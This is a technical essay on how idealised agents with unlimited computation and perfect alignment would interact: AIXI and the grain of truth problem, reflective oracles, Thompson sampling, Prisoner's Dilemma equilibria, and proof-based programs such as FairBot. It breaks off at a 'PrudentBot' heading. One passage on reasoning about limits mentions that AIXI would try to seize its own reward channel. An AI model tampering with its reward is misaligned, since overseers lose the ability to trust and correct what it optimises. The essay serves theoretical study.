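# What agents with unlimited computation and perfect alignment would do in the long run

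## The idealisations and the concepts used

Theorists of the far future often reason about idealised agents. They call anything an agent if it chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks higher, such as a person, a company, a machine, or perhaps a whole civilisation if it acts as one. They commonly make two idealising assumptions. Unbounded compute means that no calculation the agent needs is too long for it. Perfect alignment means that an agent pursues exactly the goal of its principal (the party it acts for), and that every copy or successor pursues exactly the goal of the original. These assumptions let theorists set aside practical obstacles and ask whether many agents would cooperate, fight or merge, and what the universe would eventually become.

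Several fields have studied parts of this question. Game theorists and computer scientists have proved theorems about ideal learners who meet in repeated games, and about programs that read each other's source code. Writers on bargaining ask why perfect reasoners would ever fight, and when they would do better to merge. More speculative work considers how one agent, or many rivals, would spread through space and divide the physically available resources. The predictions conflict, in fair part because authors differ in how much they assume when they call an agent "unbounded" or "perfect".

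### Three strengths of unbounded compute

At its weakest, the assumption lets an agent compute any computable function, meaning any function for which some program always stops with the right answer. The agent gets whatever time and memory that program needs. It could play perfect chess, for example. A game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of legal games is finite, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching all of it. This example comes from *unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. Even this agent can get stuck when it has to predict another agent like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how player 1 runs player 2's program, which runs player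 1's program, and so on for ever. Extra time does not help, because neither program stops.

A stronger assumption lets the agent act on the result of a search through all proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies such agents. One example cooperates if there is a proof in arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if there is none. A program that checks proofs one by one will eventually find the right proof if it exists. Otherwise the search never ends, and no program can recognise this in every case. Following the rule "defect if there is no proof" can therefore require more than ordinary computation.

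The strongest of the three assumptions is limit-computable reasoning. A function *f* is limit-computable if some program, given an input *x* and a number of steps *k*, produces guesses φ(*x*, *k*) that converge to *f*(*x*) as *k* grows. Wyeth and colleagues contrast this with an estimable function, where the guess after *k* steps is guaranteed to lie within 1/*k* of the truth. For a limit-computable function, the guesses eventually get as close to the truth as one likes, but the program gives no bound on the error at any step. Proof search is an example. A program can answer "no proof" until it finds a proof, and "proof" from then on. The answer changes at most once and is right in the end, but someone watching a long run of "no proof" cannot tell whether it is final. The agents that Wyeth and colleagues construct, which reason about one another using a device called a reflective oracle,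 are limit-computable.

The best-known ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, shows why the grade matters. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is more computationally powerful than any environment it can learn about. This is harmless while AIXI is alone but becomes a problem once its environment contains another AIXI.

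### Two kinds of perfect alignment

An aligned agent pursues exactly what its principal wants, and an aligned copy or successor pursues exactly what the original agent wanted. Demski and Garrabrant treat both as forms of one problem, in which an initial agent decides what a more capable agent will be like. They add that for an agent that is part of its environment, building a faithful successor is not deeply different from keeping its own goals fixed.

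Long-run predictions require separating alignment with a principal, which determines whose goal an agent starts with, from alignment between copies, which determines whether they still share one goal later. Either can hold without the other. A machine might serve its owner exactly while its copies gradually move away from the goal over many generations (goal drift). Or a lineage of copies might forever preserve a goal that nobody asked for.

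Unlimited computation does not provide either kind of alignment. A human principal may be unable to specify what she wants, however much computation is available. An agent with an explicit goal can copy it exactly into a successor, but it must also trust the successor's reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant call the difficulty here the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the agent wants to accept whatever its successor proves, and both use the same axioms. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that if a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. An agent that accepted that implication for every sentence could therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. Agents that trust their successors without justification avoid the contradiction but may put a task off forever, since each can leave it to its successor.

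*Unbounded analysis* rejects as a cheat any solution in which the original simulates its successor in full and checks every consequence. The original would have to be larger than the successor, and nobody wants a theory of self-improvement in which each generation must be smaller than the last. Demski and Garrabrant report positive results only for limited sorts of agent, such as those that aim to meet a threshold of acceptability instead of reaching a maximum. Models of the far future therefore mostly have to assume perfect successors.

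Being faithful to a goal also does not determine what an agent believes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent. If the two share values and face the same problems, she must still defer completely to the agent's expectations. If their values differ, the alignment must be nearly perfect. Delegating only one type of decision requires far less, and can make sense under moderate misalignment if the agent knows more or can do more than she does. The stricter conditions apply to an agent that sends a copy to another galaxy, because the copy will have to decide nearly everything by itself.

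### Utility, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. The expected utility of an act *A* is a weighted average over the possible states of the world *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*Sᵢ* if *A*) × U(*A* and *Sᵢ*)

When several agents act, the states include what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, an agent can gain at most ε by doing so. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

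The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how equilibrium and improvement come apart. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs in every later example are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although joint cooperation would be a Pareto improvement. Joint cooperation is an ε-Nash equilibrium once ε reaches 1, so the size of ε matters when a theorem guarantees such an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, and needs only their order. Their sizes start to matter when a player is unsure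 what the other will do.

They matter most in a dispute over how to read "P(*Sᵢ* if *A*)". Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two isolated players who are psychological twins and know it. A causal reasoner treats the chance *q* that the twin cooperates as fixed, because its own choice cannot affect the twin's. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting 1 + 2*q*, so it defects. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as a sign of the twin's. If the twins choose alike with probability *p*, whichever act it chooses, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 3 − 2*p*, so it cooperates when *p* is above three quarters. Neither reasoner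 has miscalculated, and more compute would not make them agree.

A credible commitment binds one's future action in a way that others can verify. If both players could commit to cooperate if and only if the other had made the same commitment, neither would gain by refusing, because a player who refused would get 1 instead of 3. Joint cooperation would then be an equilibrium of the game that includes these commitments.

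### What the two assumptions leave out

Agents with unlimited computation and perfect alignment can still have opposing goals. If Shannon's perfect chess program plays a copy of itself, and each is faithful to its own side, a win for one is still a loss for the other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates "vertical" coordination, between a principal and the agent that serves it, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals. Complete success on the vertical problem gives a human and her machine a pure common interest, but it does not give them a common interest with the neighbour and his machine. Two perfectly aligned agents with different principals can remain opponents for as long as their principals would.

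Agents that share a goal may still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone is safe if all drivers keep left or all keep right, but not if some do each. An agent can work out that both conventions are equilibria and still not know which one the oncoming driver has chosen.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can match its specification perfectly, values included, and still make things worse among other adaptive systems. Several equilibria are usually possible, and greater capability does not ensure that the systems reach a good one. In the paper's imagined restaurant market, booking agents make phantom reservations for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty on a fully booked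 evening. The paper mainly criticises training AI as if the world did not react to it, a mistake an ideal game theorist would not make. But the problem of multiple equilibria remains even for ideal agents.

The idealisations also don't include shared information. Unbounded compute removes uncertainty about what follows from the facts an agent has. The ideal reasoner that Demski and Garrabrant describe may not know which game it is playing, but it knows what the rules of a given game imply. Computation alone can't reveal facts the agent lacks, which may include an opponent's strength or resolve.

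Neither assumption implies that agents can make binding commitments. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one they get, and they argue that capability alone may not prevent costly conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences). In the introduction to the same series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the research group Center on Long-Term Risk says that credible commitment and the disclosure of private information can avert some conflicts, but cannot by themselves fix miscoordination or preferences that favour conflict. Both also face fundamental computational hurdles.

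The agents are also still bound by physics. However intelligent they are, they cannot send signals faster than light or use more matter than the universe contains. A correction takes at least a million years to reach a copy a million light years away, which is why some theorists think the limits of alignment will determine how large future agents can be. Unlimited computation, taken literally, conflicts with finite energy, so anyone who assumes both has to specify which calculations they treat as using no energy.

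### Why theorists reason about limits

*Unbounded analysis* gives several reasons for the method. The best is that it exposes confusion, because someone who cannot solve a problem even in principle does not yet understand it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because the opponent's reply does not follow with necessity from the position. He lacked the idea of a search tree, which a faster machine would not have given him. Shannon supplied that idea in a program that nobody could run. A solution in principle can still be far from a working one, and it took another 47 years and further insights before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match.

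Exact ideals also make arguments easier to settle. When critics observed that AIXI would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could answer that Hutter had meant something else, because he had specified AIXI completely. Advanced agents may also come to resemble the ideal. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones appear to a human simply to make good moves. This last reason is weaker for the questions at issue. Better chess programs can converge because every position has a correct value, but in a game with several equilibria, such as driving, "closer to ideal play" may not single out any behaviour.

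The standard worry is that behaviour in the limit may be a poor guide to behaviour near it. Sometimes the two agree. Barasz and colleagues note that their proof-searching agents have versions that stop at proofs of some length *N*, and that with suitable parameters all their theorems hold for these too. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two can differ. If two players know they will meet exactly a million times, both should defect in the last round, hence in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Without a last round, this argument cannot start, and patient players can sustain cooperation.

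Demski and Garrabrant give a stranger case, the five-and-ten problem, in which more compute makes an agent choose worse. The agent may take \$5 or \$10 and cares only about money. It searches for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to more money than taking the \$10. If it finds one it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. If the sentence "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing" were provable, a long enough search would find the proof and the agent would take the \$5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the sentence is true if it is provable. The agent's own axioms are enough to prove this, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the sentence is provable. The agent should find no proof in a short search and take the \$10, but with a long enough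 search it always takes the \$5. This is a flaw in the agent's design that a different design might avoid. Still, anyone who had tested this agent only with short searches would have predicted the opposite of what it does in the limit.

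## Universal learners that meet in an unknown game

When several ideal learners meet in a game whose rules none of them knows, each must learn from experience what the game is, whether anyone else is playing, and how the others play. Hutter's AIXI seems suited to this because it treats other players as part of its environment, but it has problems when another player is also an AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses an action

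Time runs in steps. At step *t* AIXI takes an action *aₜ* and receives a percept *eₜ*, made up of an observation and a reward *rₜ* between 0 and 1. AIXI does not know what produces the percepts. Its preference for short descriptions takes the form of a weight 2^(−K(ν)) on each computable environment ν, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of all their predictions is a single forecast, the universal mixture ξ:

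ξ(*e₁…eₜ* | *a₁…aₜ*) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(*e₁…eₜ* | *a₁…aₜ*)

AIXI then plans as if ξ were the true environment. It takes the action *aₜ* with the highest value of

Σ(*eₜ*) max(*aₜ₊₁*) Σ(*eₜ₊₁*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*eₘ*) [γₜ*rₜ* + … + γₘ*rₘ*] × ξ(*eₜ…eₘ* | history, *aₜ…aₘ*)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the probability of one particular future, given what has happened so far and what AIXI does next. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future, with discount weights γ that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come back, and each "max" picks AIXI's best reply to them, so later moves in the plan depend on earlier percepts. The last step in the plan is *m*, and for the exact agent it grows without limit.

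AIXI learns by updating the weights of the environments in ξ. Suppose only two environments fit what it has seen so far. One has a 10-bit program and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button. The other has a 12-bit program and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the right button. The first has four times the weight of the second because its program is two bits shorter, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 from the left button and 0.2 from the right, and presses left. If no reward comes, it rules out the first environment and presses right from then on.

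Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not those of actions it never tries.

### Two AIXIs and the grain of truth

AIXI is uncomputable partly because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will ever produce another percept. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proved that the exact agent is not even limit-computable, although versions that come within a fixed ε of the best value are. Exact ties are one obstacle, because a program that approximates the values of two actions ever more closely may never determine whether they are equal.

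If the first AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, no program generates that environment, because no program generates the second agent's moves. The first agent's prior (its probabilities before any evidence) therefore gives the true environment zero weight. Bayesian updating multiplies weights, so no evidence can raise that weight above zero. The second agent has the same problem. Each might still predict the other tolerably well, but the theorems that guarantee this no longer apply. Adding the missing agent to the possibilities each one considers doesn't help by itself, because the best response to the larger set is usually another strategy outside it.

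Game theorists had run into the same problem without AIXI. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat one game forever, see one another's moves, and act optimally on their beliefs. They proved that such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best response to a prior over that class.

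A class containing only the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium qualifies, but it leaves the players with nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large to qualify, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every strategy in it a positive probability.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one small class of strategies contains a best response to any prior over its members. It consists of grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, and every variant that also starts defecting unprovoked at some fixed round. A player who expects only such opponents should cooperate until it thinks an unprovoked defection is likely enough, and then defect first. That plan is one of the variants. The property fails if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. After a defection, it may then be better to offer cooperation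 again in case the opponent is playing tit for tat, and no strategy in the class does that. Leike describes this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

For two decades nobody found a large class, and there were theorems suggesting that nobody would. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) considered games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, one winning if the sides match and the other if they differ. He showed that no class of strategies meets four conditions at once:

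- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class survives simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Every player always has a nearly best response available within the class.
- For every randomising strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.

The Prisoner's Dilemma escapes this theorem, because defecting is always the better move there in a single round.

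Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) gave a different argument, using matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. If a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff, exact equality has probability zero, so the players do not randomise. But an opponent who can predict a player's choice will exploit it. So either the players fail to predict each other or they do not act rationally on their predictions.

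### Oracles that may toss a coin

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) supplied the device that gets around these results. They wanted a game theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of the environment, like rocks or clouds. That requires programs that can reason about programs like themselves without falling into an endless loop.

An oracle here is a black box that programs can consult. A query names a program, an input and a number *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*. The oracle is reflective because the program in the query may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. A program that sometimes fails to halt leaves some probability unassigned, and the oracle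 may divide this between the possible outputs in any way that keeps its answers consistent.

The obvious way to break such an oracle is with a program that asks the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. The program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

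- If *q* is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle was obliged to answer yes every time, and *q* should have been 1.
- If *q* is above one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle was obliged to answer no every time, and *q* should have been 0.
- If *q* is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and this is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

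Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin. This randomness also limits what programs can learn from the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide whether arbitrary programs halt. If one could, a contrary program could use the same method to calculate the oracle's answer about itself, without asking the oracle for it, and then contradict that answer without any randomness.

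A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, whose expected values *V*(α) and *V*(β) lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + (*V*(α) − *V*(β))/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. The player takes α if the oracle answers yes and β if it answers no. If the values are exactly tied, the oracle may randomise its answer, with odds that must be consistent with its answers about all the other players. A Bayesian player never needs to randomise for its own sake, since either action will do in a tie, and mixed strategies enter the theory through the oracle's randomisation.

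The class that solves the problem contains every strategy a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. It includes all computable strategies and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. Nachbar's theorem does not rule it out because the fourth condition fails. If all the programs are numbered, one strategy uses the oracle at step *t* to find what program number *t* would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program disagrees with this strategy at some step, so none can always choose actions to which the strategy gives positive probability. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class is countable and cannot accommodate payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two values exactly equal, because it has freedom in how it answers about programs that never halt.

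### Known games, unknown games and Thompson sampling

If players know the game they are repeating, plain Bayesian reasoning is enough. Wyeth and colleagues give each player a prior that covers the whole oracle class and let each act optimally on it. For every ε above zero, with probability 1, the players from some time onward behave much as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium. Each player sees the others' moves but not their source code, and needs to know only its own payoffs. The 2016 paper claimed that this result follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but only if all the players know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues say that the paper did not prove the result and that this condition is unnecessary.

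The set-up doesn't require the players to look for an equilibrium. A Bayesian who has seen an opponent at rock, paper, scissors play mostly rock will play paper instead of randomising evenly as the textbook equilibrium requires. Equilibrium emerges because everyone is learning and everyone's prior allows for the strategies the others are using.

In an unknown game this can fail even though every prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. The matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and its opponent could win every round by showing the opposite of the matcher's predictable sequence. Neither changes, because each has a prior on which leaving its routine very probably leads to a reward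 of 0 forever.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior and show how to build one for any computable routine by mixing two environments. One is the ordinary universal mixture ξ. The other is identical to ξ while the agent follows the routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. This punishing environment gets 1/ε times the weight of ξ. Both environments make the same predictions as long as the agent follows the routine, so no observation can change their relative weights. After a deviation, only ξ can still give any reward, and its share of the total weight is ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, deviating is worth at most about 0.0099, so the agent sticks to the routine if it expects more than 0.01 from it. Players who know they are playing matching pennies don't have this problem, because that game contains no such punishment.

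Thompson sampling gets agents out of the trap by adding a dose of randomness. Instead of averaging over all the environments it considers possible, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one environment at random, with each environment's current probability as its chance of selection.
2. It follows the best strategy for that environment, as if it were certain of it, until only a small fraction ε of its discounted future remains. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and ε is 0.01, this takes 44 steps.
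3. It updates its probabilities on everything it has seen, and draws again with a smaller ε.

An agent that gives the punishing environment a probability of 99% will still draw a different environment about once in a hundred draws. It then breaks its routine, sees that the punishment doesn't come, and gives up its dogmatic belief. It follows each draw for a long time because a single unusual action often reveals little.

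In the unknown-game theorem, every player uses Thompson sampling over all environments that a program with the shared oracle can generate. For any computable game and any ε above zero, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players need not know at the start that anyone else exists, and they may discount the future differently and resample at different times. In matching pennies, each player can secure an average of one half by tossing a fair coin, so each ends up with at least one half minus ε. Since the two averages add up to 1, neither can get more than one half plus ε.

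However, the theorem's standard of success, asymptotic optimality, compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from the present history onwards. An agent whose experiment has led to zero reward forever meets this standard perfectly, because nothing it could do now would be better. The resulting equilibrium is also weak. Leike and colleagues show that players who start out knowing the game and each other's strategies can play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which everyone would respond optimally even after events that never occur. Learners can't reach that in general, because they never find out about the parts of the game they don't visit.

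### Why equilibrium predicts so little

It is tempting to conclude that universal learners would end up cooperating. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they might. Take the same payoffs as before, and let each round count δ times as much as the one before it, where δ is the discount factor. If both play grim trigger, each receives 2 per round for ever, worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once and 1 per round afterwards, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

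2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ½.

So a player who cares about tomorrow at least half as much as today has no reason to break the arrangement. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Leike uses 1, ¾, ¼ and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which lowers it to one third.

But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor. Against a player who will always defect, cooperating lowers the round's payoff from 1 to 0 and gains nothing later. There are many equilibria in between. For example, both players could cooperate only in even-numbered rounds and threaten permanent defection if either fails to, which is an equilibrium when δ is above about 0.71. A theorem that learners converge to some equilibrium therefore doesn't establish which one they reach. As Leike says in his thesis, convergence does not imply that two Thompson samplers will end up cooperating. The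 outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

The small class of grim-trigger variants shows how much can hang on the prior. Suppose that in each round, as long as nobody has defected, a player gives probability *q* to the opponent defecting right now. It is deciding whether to defect now or one round later. Waiting costs exactly 1 in the current round, whatever the opponent does. It pays off only if the opponent cooperates both now and in the next round, which has probability (1 − *q*)². In that case the player collects 3 next round instead of 1. Waiting is therefore worth it when

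2δ(1 − *q*)² ≥ 1.

For quite patient players (δ = 0.9), the limit on *q* is about 25%. Suppose both players start with *q* at 20% and also give a very small probability to an opponent who never defects unprovoked. Both cooperate in the first round, which makes the peaceful opponent slightly more likely and lowers *q*, so they keep cooperating forever. If they start at 30% instead, both defect in the first round and never stop. The two pairs face the same payoffs, are equally patient, reason perfectly and have priors that contain a grain of truth, but the cooperating pair earns twice as much per round.

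Thompson sampling does not clearly favour the better outcome either. If a learner experiments with a single defection against an agent playing grim trigger, it permanently loses that agent's cooperation. Defecting is then its best response, and the theorem still holds, as it would if both had always cooperated.

Still, the theorems rule out joint cooperation without a threat of retaliation. It is not an equilibrium, because either player could take 3 instead of 2 with no later penalty. Since convergence holds for every ε, however small, players who meet the theorem's conditions cannot settle into it. They can sustain cooperation only if each expects the later losses from defecting to outweigh the immediate gain.

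### How much rests on the prior, the oracle and the limit

The choice of universal prior hardly matters for pure prediction. Measuring a program's length requires choosing a programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine), but a different language changes the total number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent that acts can forever avoid the evidence that would correct it. This can't happen to an agent that only predicts, because it sees what happens whatever it guessed.

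Leike and Hutter show that if an agent cares only about a finite number of steps, then for any strategy there is a universal prior under which that strategy is the only optimal one. Another prior makes every strategy equally good. It comes from a programming language in which each program begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions, one bit per step of its life, so that nothing the agent does affects what it expects to see. Leike and Hutter concede that this language is unnatural, because it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. Allowing only natural programming languages might avoid these results, since a natural one would plausibly give little weight to environments that punish arbitrary deviations. However, they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine.

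In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a dogmatic prior sustains defection more reliably than cooperation. If the payoffs are divided by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1, an agent with a dogmatic prior in favour of always defecting expects at least one third per round. This is far above any small ε, so the agent never tries cooperating. An agent with a dogmatic prior in favour of always cooperating gets 0 per round against a defector. Once its expected reward falls below ε, the threatened punishment is no longer worse than continuing to cooperate, and the prior no longer guarantees that it will do so.

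*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on learning among many agents, restates the problem of bad priors and again recommends exploration, such as Thompson sampling. Exploration fixes the failure to reach a best response, but which equilibrium the agents reach still depends on their priors and on luck.

The shared oracle is harder to defend than the prior, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how to justify assuming that all players consult the same one. Many reflective oracles exist, and they disagree wherever several answers would be consistent. Suppose two drivers know the game and each works out a best response to the other. Both drivers keep left under one consistent oracle and right under another. If they use different oracles, each may respond perfectly to a wrong prediction of the other, and they crash. Sharing an oracle prevents this, so part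 of the players' coordination comes from the assumption that they share one.

Learners are at less risk than these drivers because they can correct a wrong guess about the other's convention. But each learner still needs the other's behaviour to fall within the class defined by its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect learners to converge even if the true environment uses no oracle, as long as it belongs to that class. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of one culture or for the parts of a single mind. They also apply the idea of a shared oracle to agents that predict their own future actions, where it is easy to accept because the agent shares the oracle only with itself. The assumption looks much weaker for civilisations that have developed in separate galaxies.

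The proof that Fallenstein and colleagues first used to describe the oracle gave no way to construct it. Leike and colleagues later found a limit-computable one. Their procedure lists all possible queries and at stage *k* holds provisional answers to the first *k*, rounded to multiples of 2^(−*k*). It runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps and checks that the answers are consistent so far. If they are, it extends them to the next query, and if it gets stuck, it goes back and revises them. Each answer eventually settles, but the procedure gives no indication of when this has happened.

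Two players who stop at a finite stage could therefore hold different provisional answers, for instance if one has a faster computer, and they would then no longer share an oracle. The convergence theorems do not bound how long the players take to approach equilibrium, so they cannot be used to determine whether a given number of rounds is enough. Leike and colleagues suggest only that practical methods could be derived from their construction.

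Older, practical methods don't need the oracle, but they lack the guarantee. In fictitious play, a player assumes that its opponent draws each move from fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from past moves, and plays the best response. If every player's behaviour settles into fixed probabilities, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. Leike notes that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because each learner treats its environment as stationary while the other learners in it keep changing.

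## Programs that can read each other's source code

Universal learners see one another's moves but not the reasoning behind them, so they can sustain cooperation only through the threat of later retaliation. If the agents are programs, they could instead show each other their source code before acting. Joint cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The program game and CliqueBot

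In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs for those actions in the original game. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The set-up assumes that the code each program reads is the code that will run, and that either every program halts or a program that runs forever counts as defecting.

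The simplest cooperative program had already appeared in the 1980s, in work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison because a program can contain a full description of itself, through a standard trick called quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The code each player submits causally affects what the opponent's program does, so neither player needs superrational reasoning, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's.

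CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same program in another language, both programs defect. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Giving CliqueBot a list of approved partners helps only with programs that somebody thought of in advance.

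### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would respond to how its opponent behaves, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Running the opponent's code can lead to the two programs simulating each other forever, so FairBot uses proofs instead. It cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with it. PA can express this because statements about programs can be coded as statements about numbers. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

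Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved using Löb's theorem. This result is hard to guess, because joint cooperation and joint defection are both consistent with their code. Each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates, so it seems that neither ever will. Andrew Critch put a version of the problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*).

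Let □φ stand for "PA proves φ", which is itself a statement that PA can express, and let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove φ. So PA can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can prove the statement itself, which stops an agent from trusting everything that its successor proves. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the hypothesis is false and PA proves only truths, then PA cannot prove that the hypothesis would be true if it were provable.

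With two FairBots, PA can vouch for a proof that both cooperate, because such a proof would itself cause them to cooperate. Let *A* be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and read ∧ as "and". Barasz and colleagues give the proof in five lines:

1. PA ⊢ (□*A* → *B*) ∧ (□*B* → *A*). This follows from FairBot's code, since each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
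2. PA ⊢ (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). If both statements are provable, both FairBots cooperate.
3. PA ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*). A proof of both statements together yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). This joins lines 3 and 2.
5. PA ⊢ *A* ∧ *B*. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

The proof doesn't require the two programs to share any code. They can be written in different languages and even search for proofs from different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms prove everything the argument needs.

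Joint defection is ruled out because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies the reverse program, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperates" and "defects" throughout the five lines shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, so CupodBot does worse against its own copy than FairBot does, even though it cooperates by default.

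### PrudentBot

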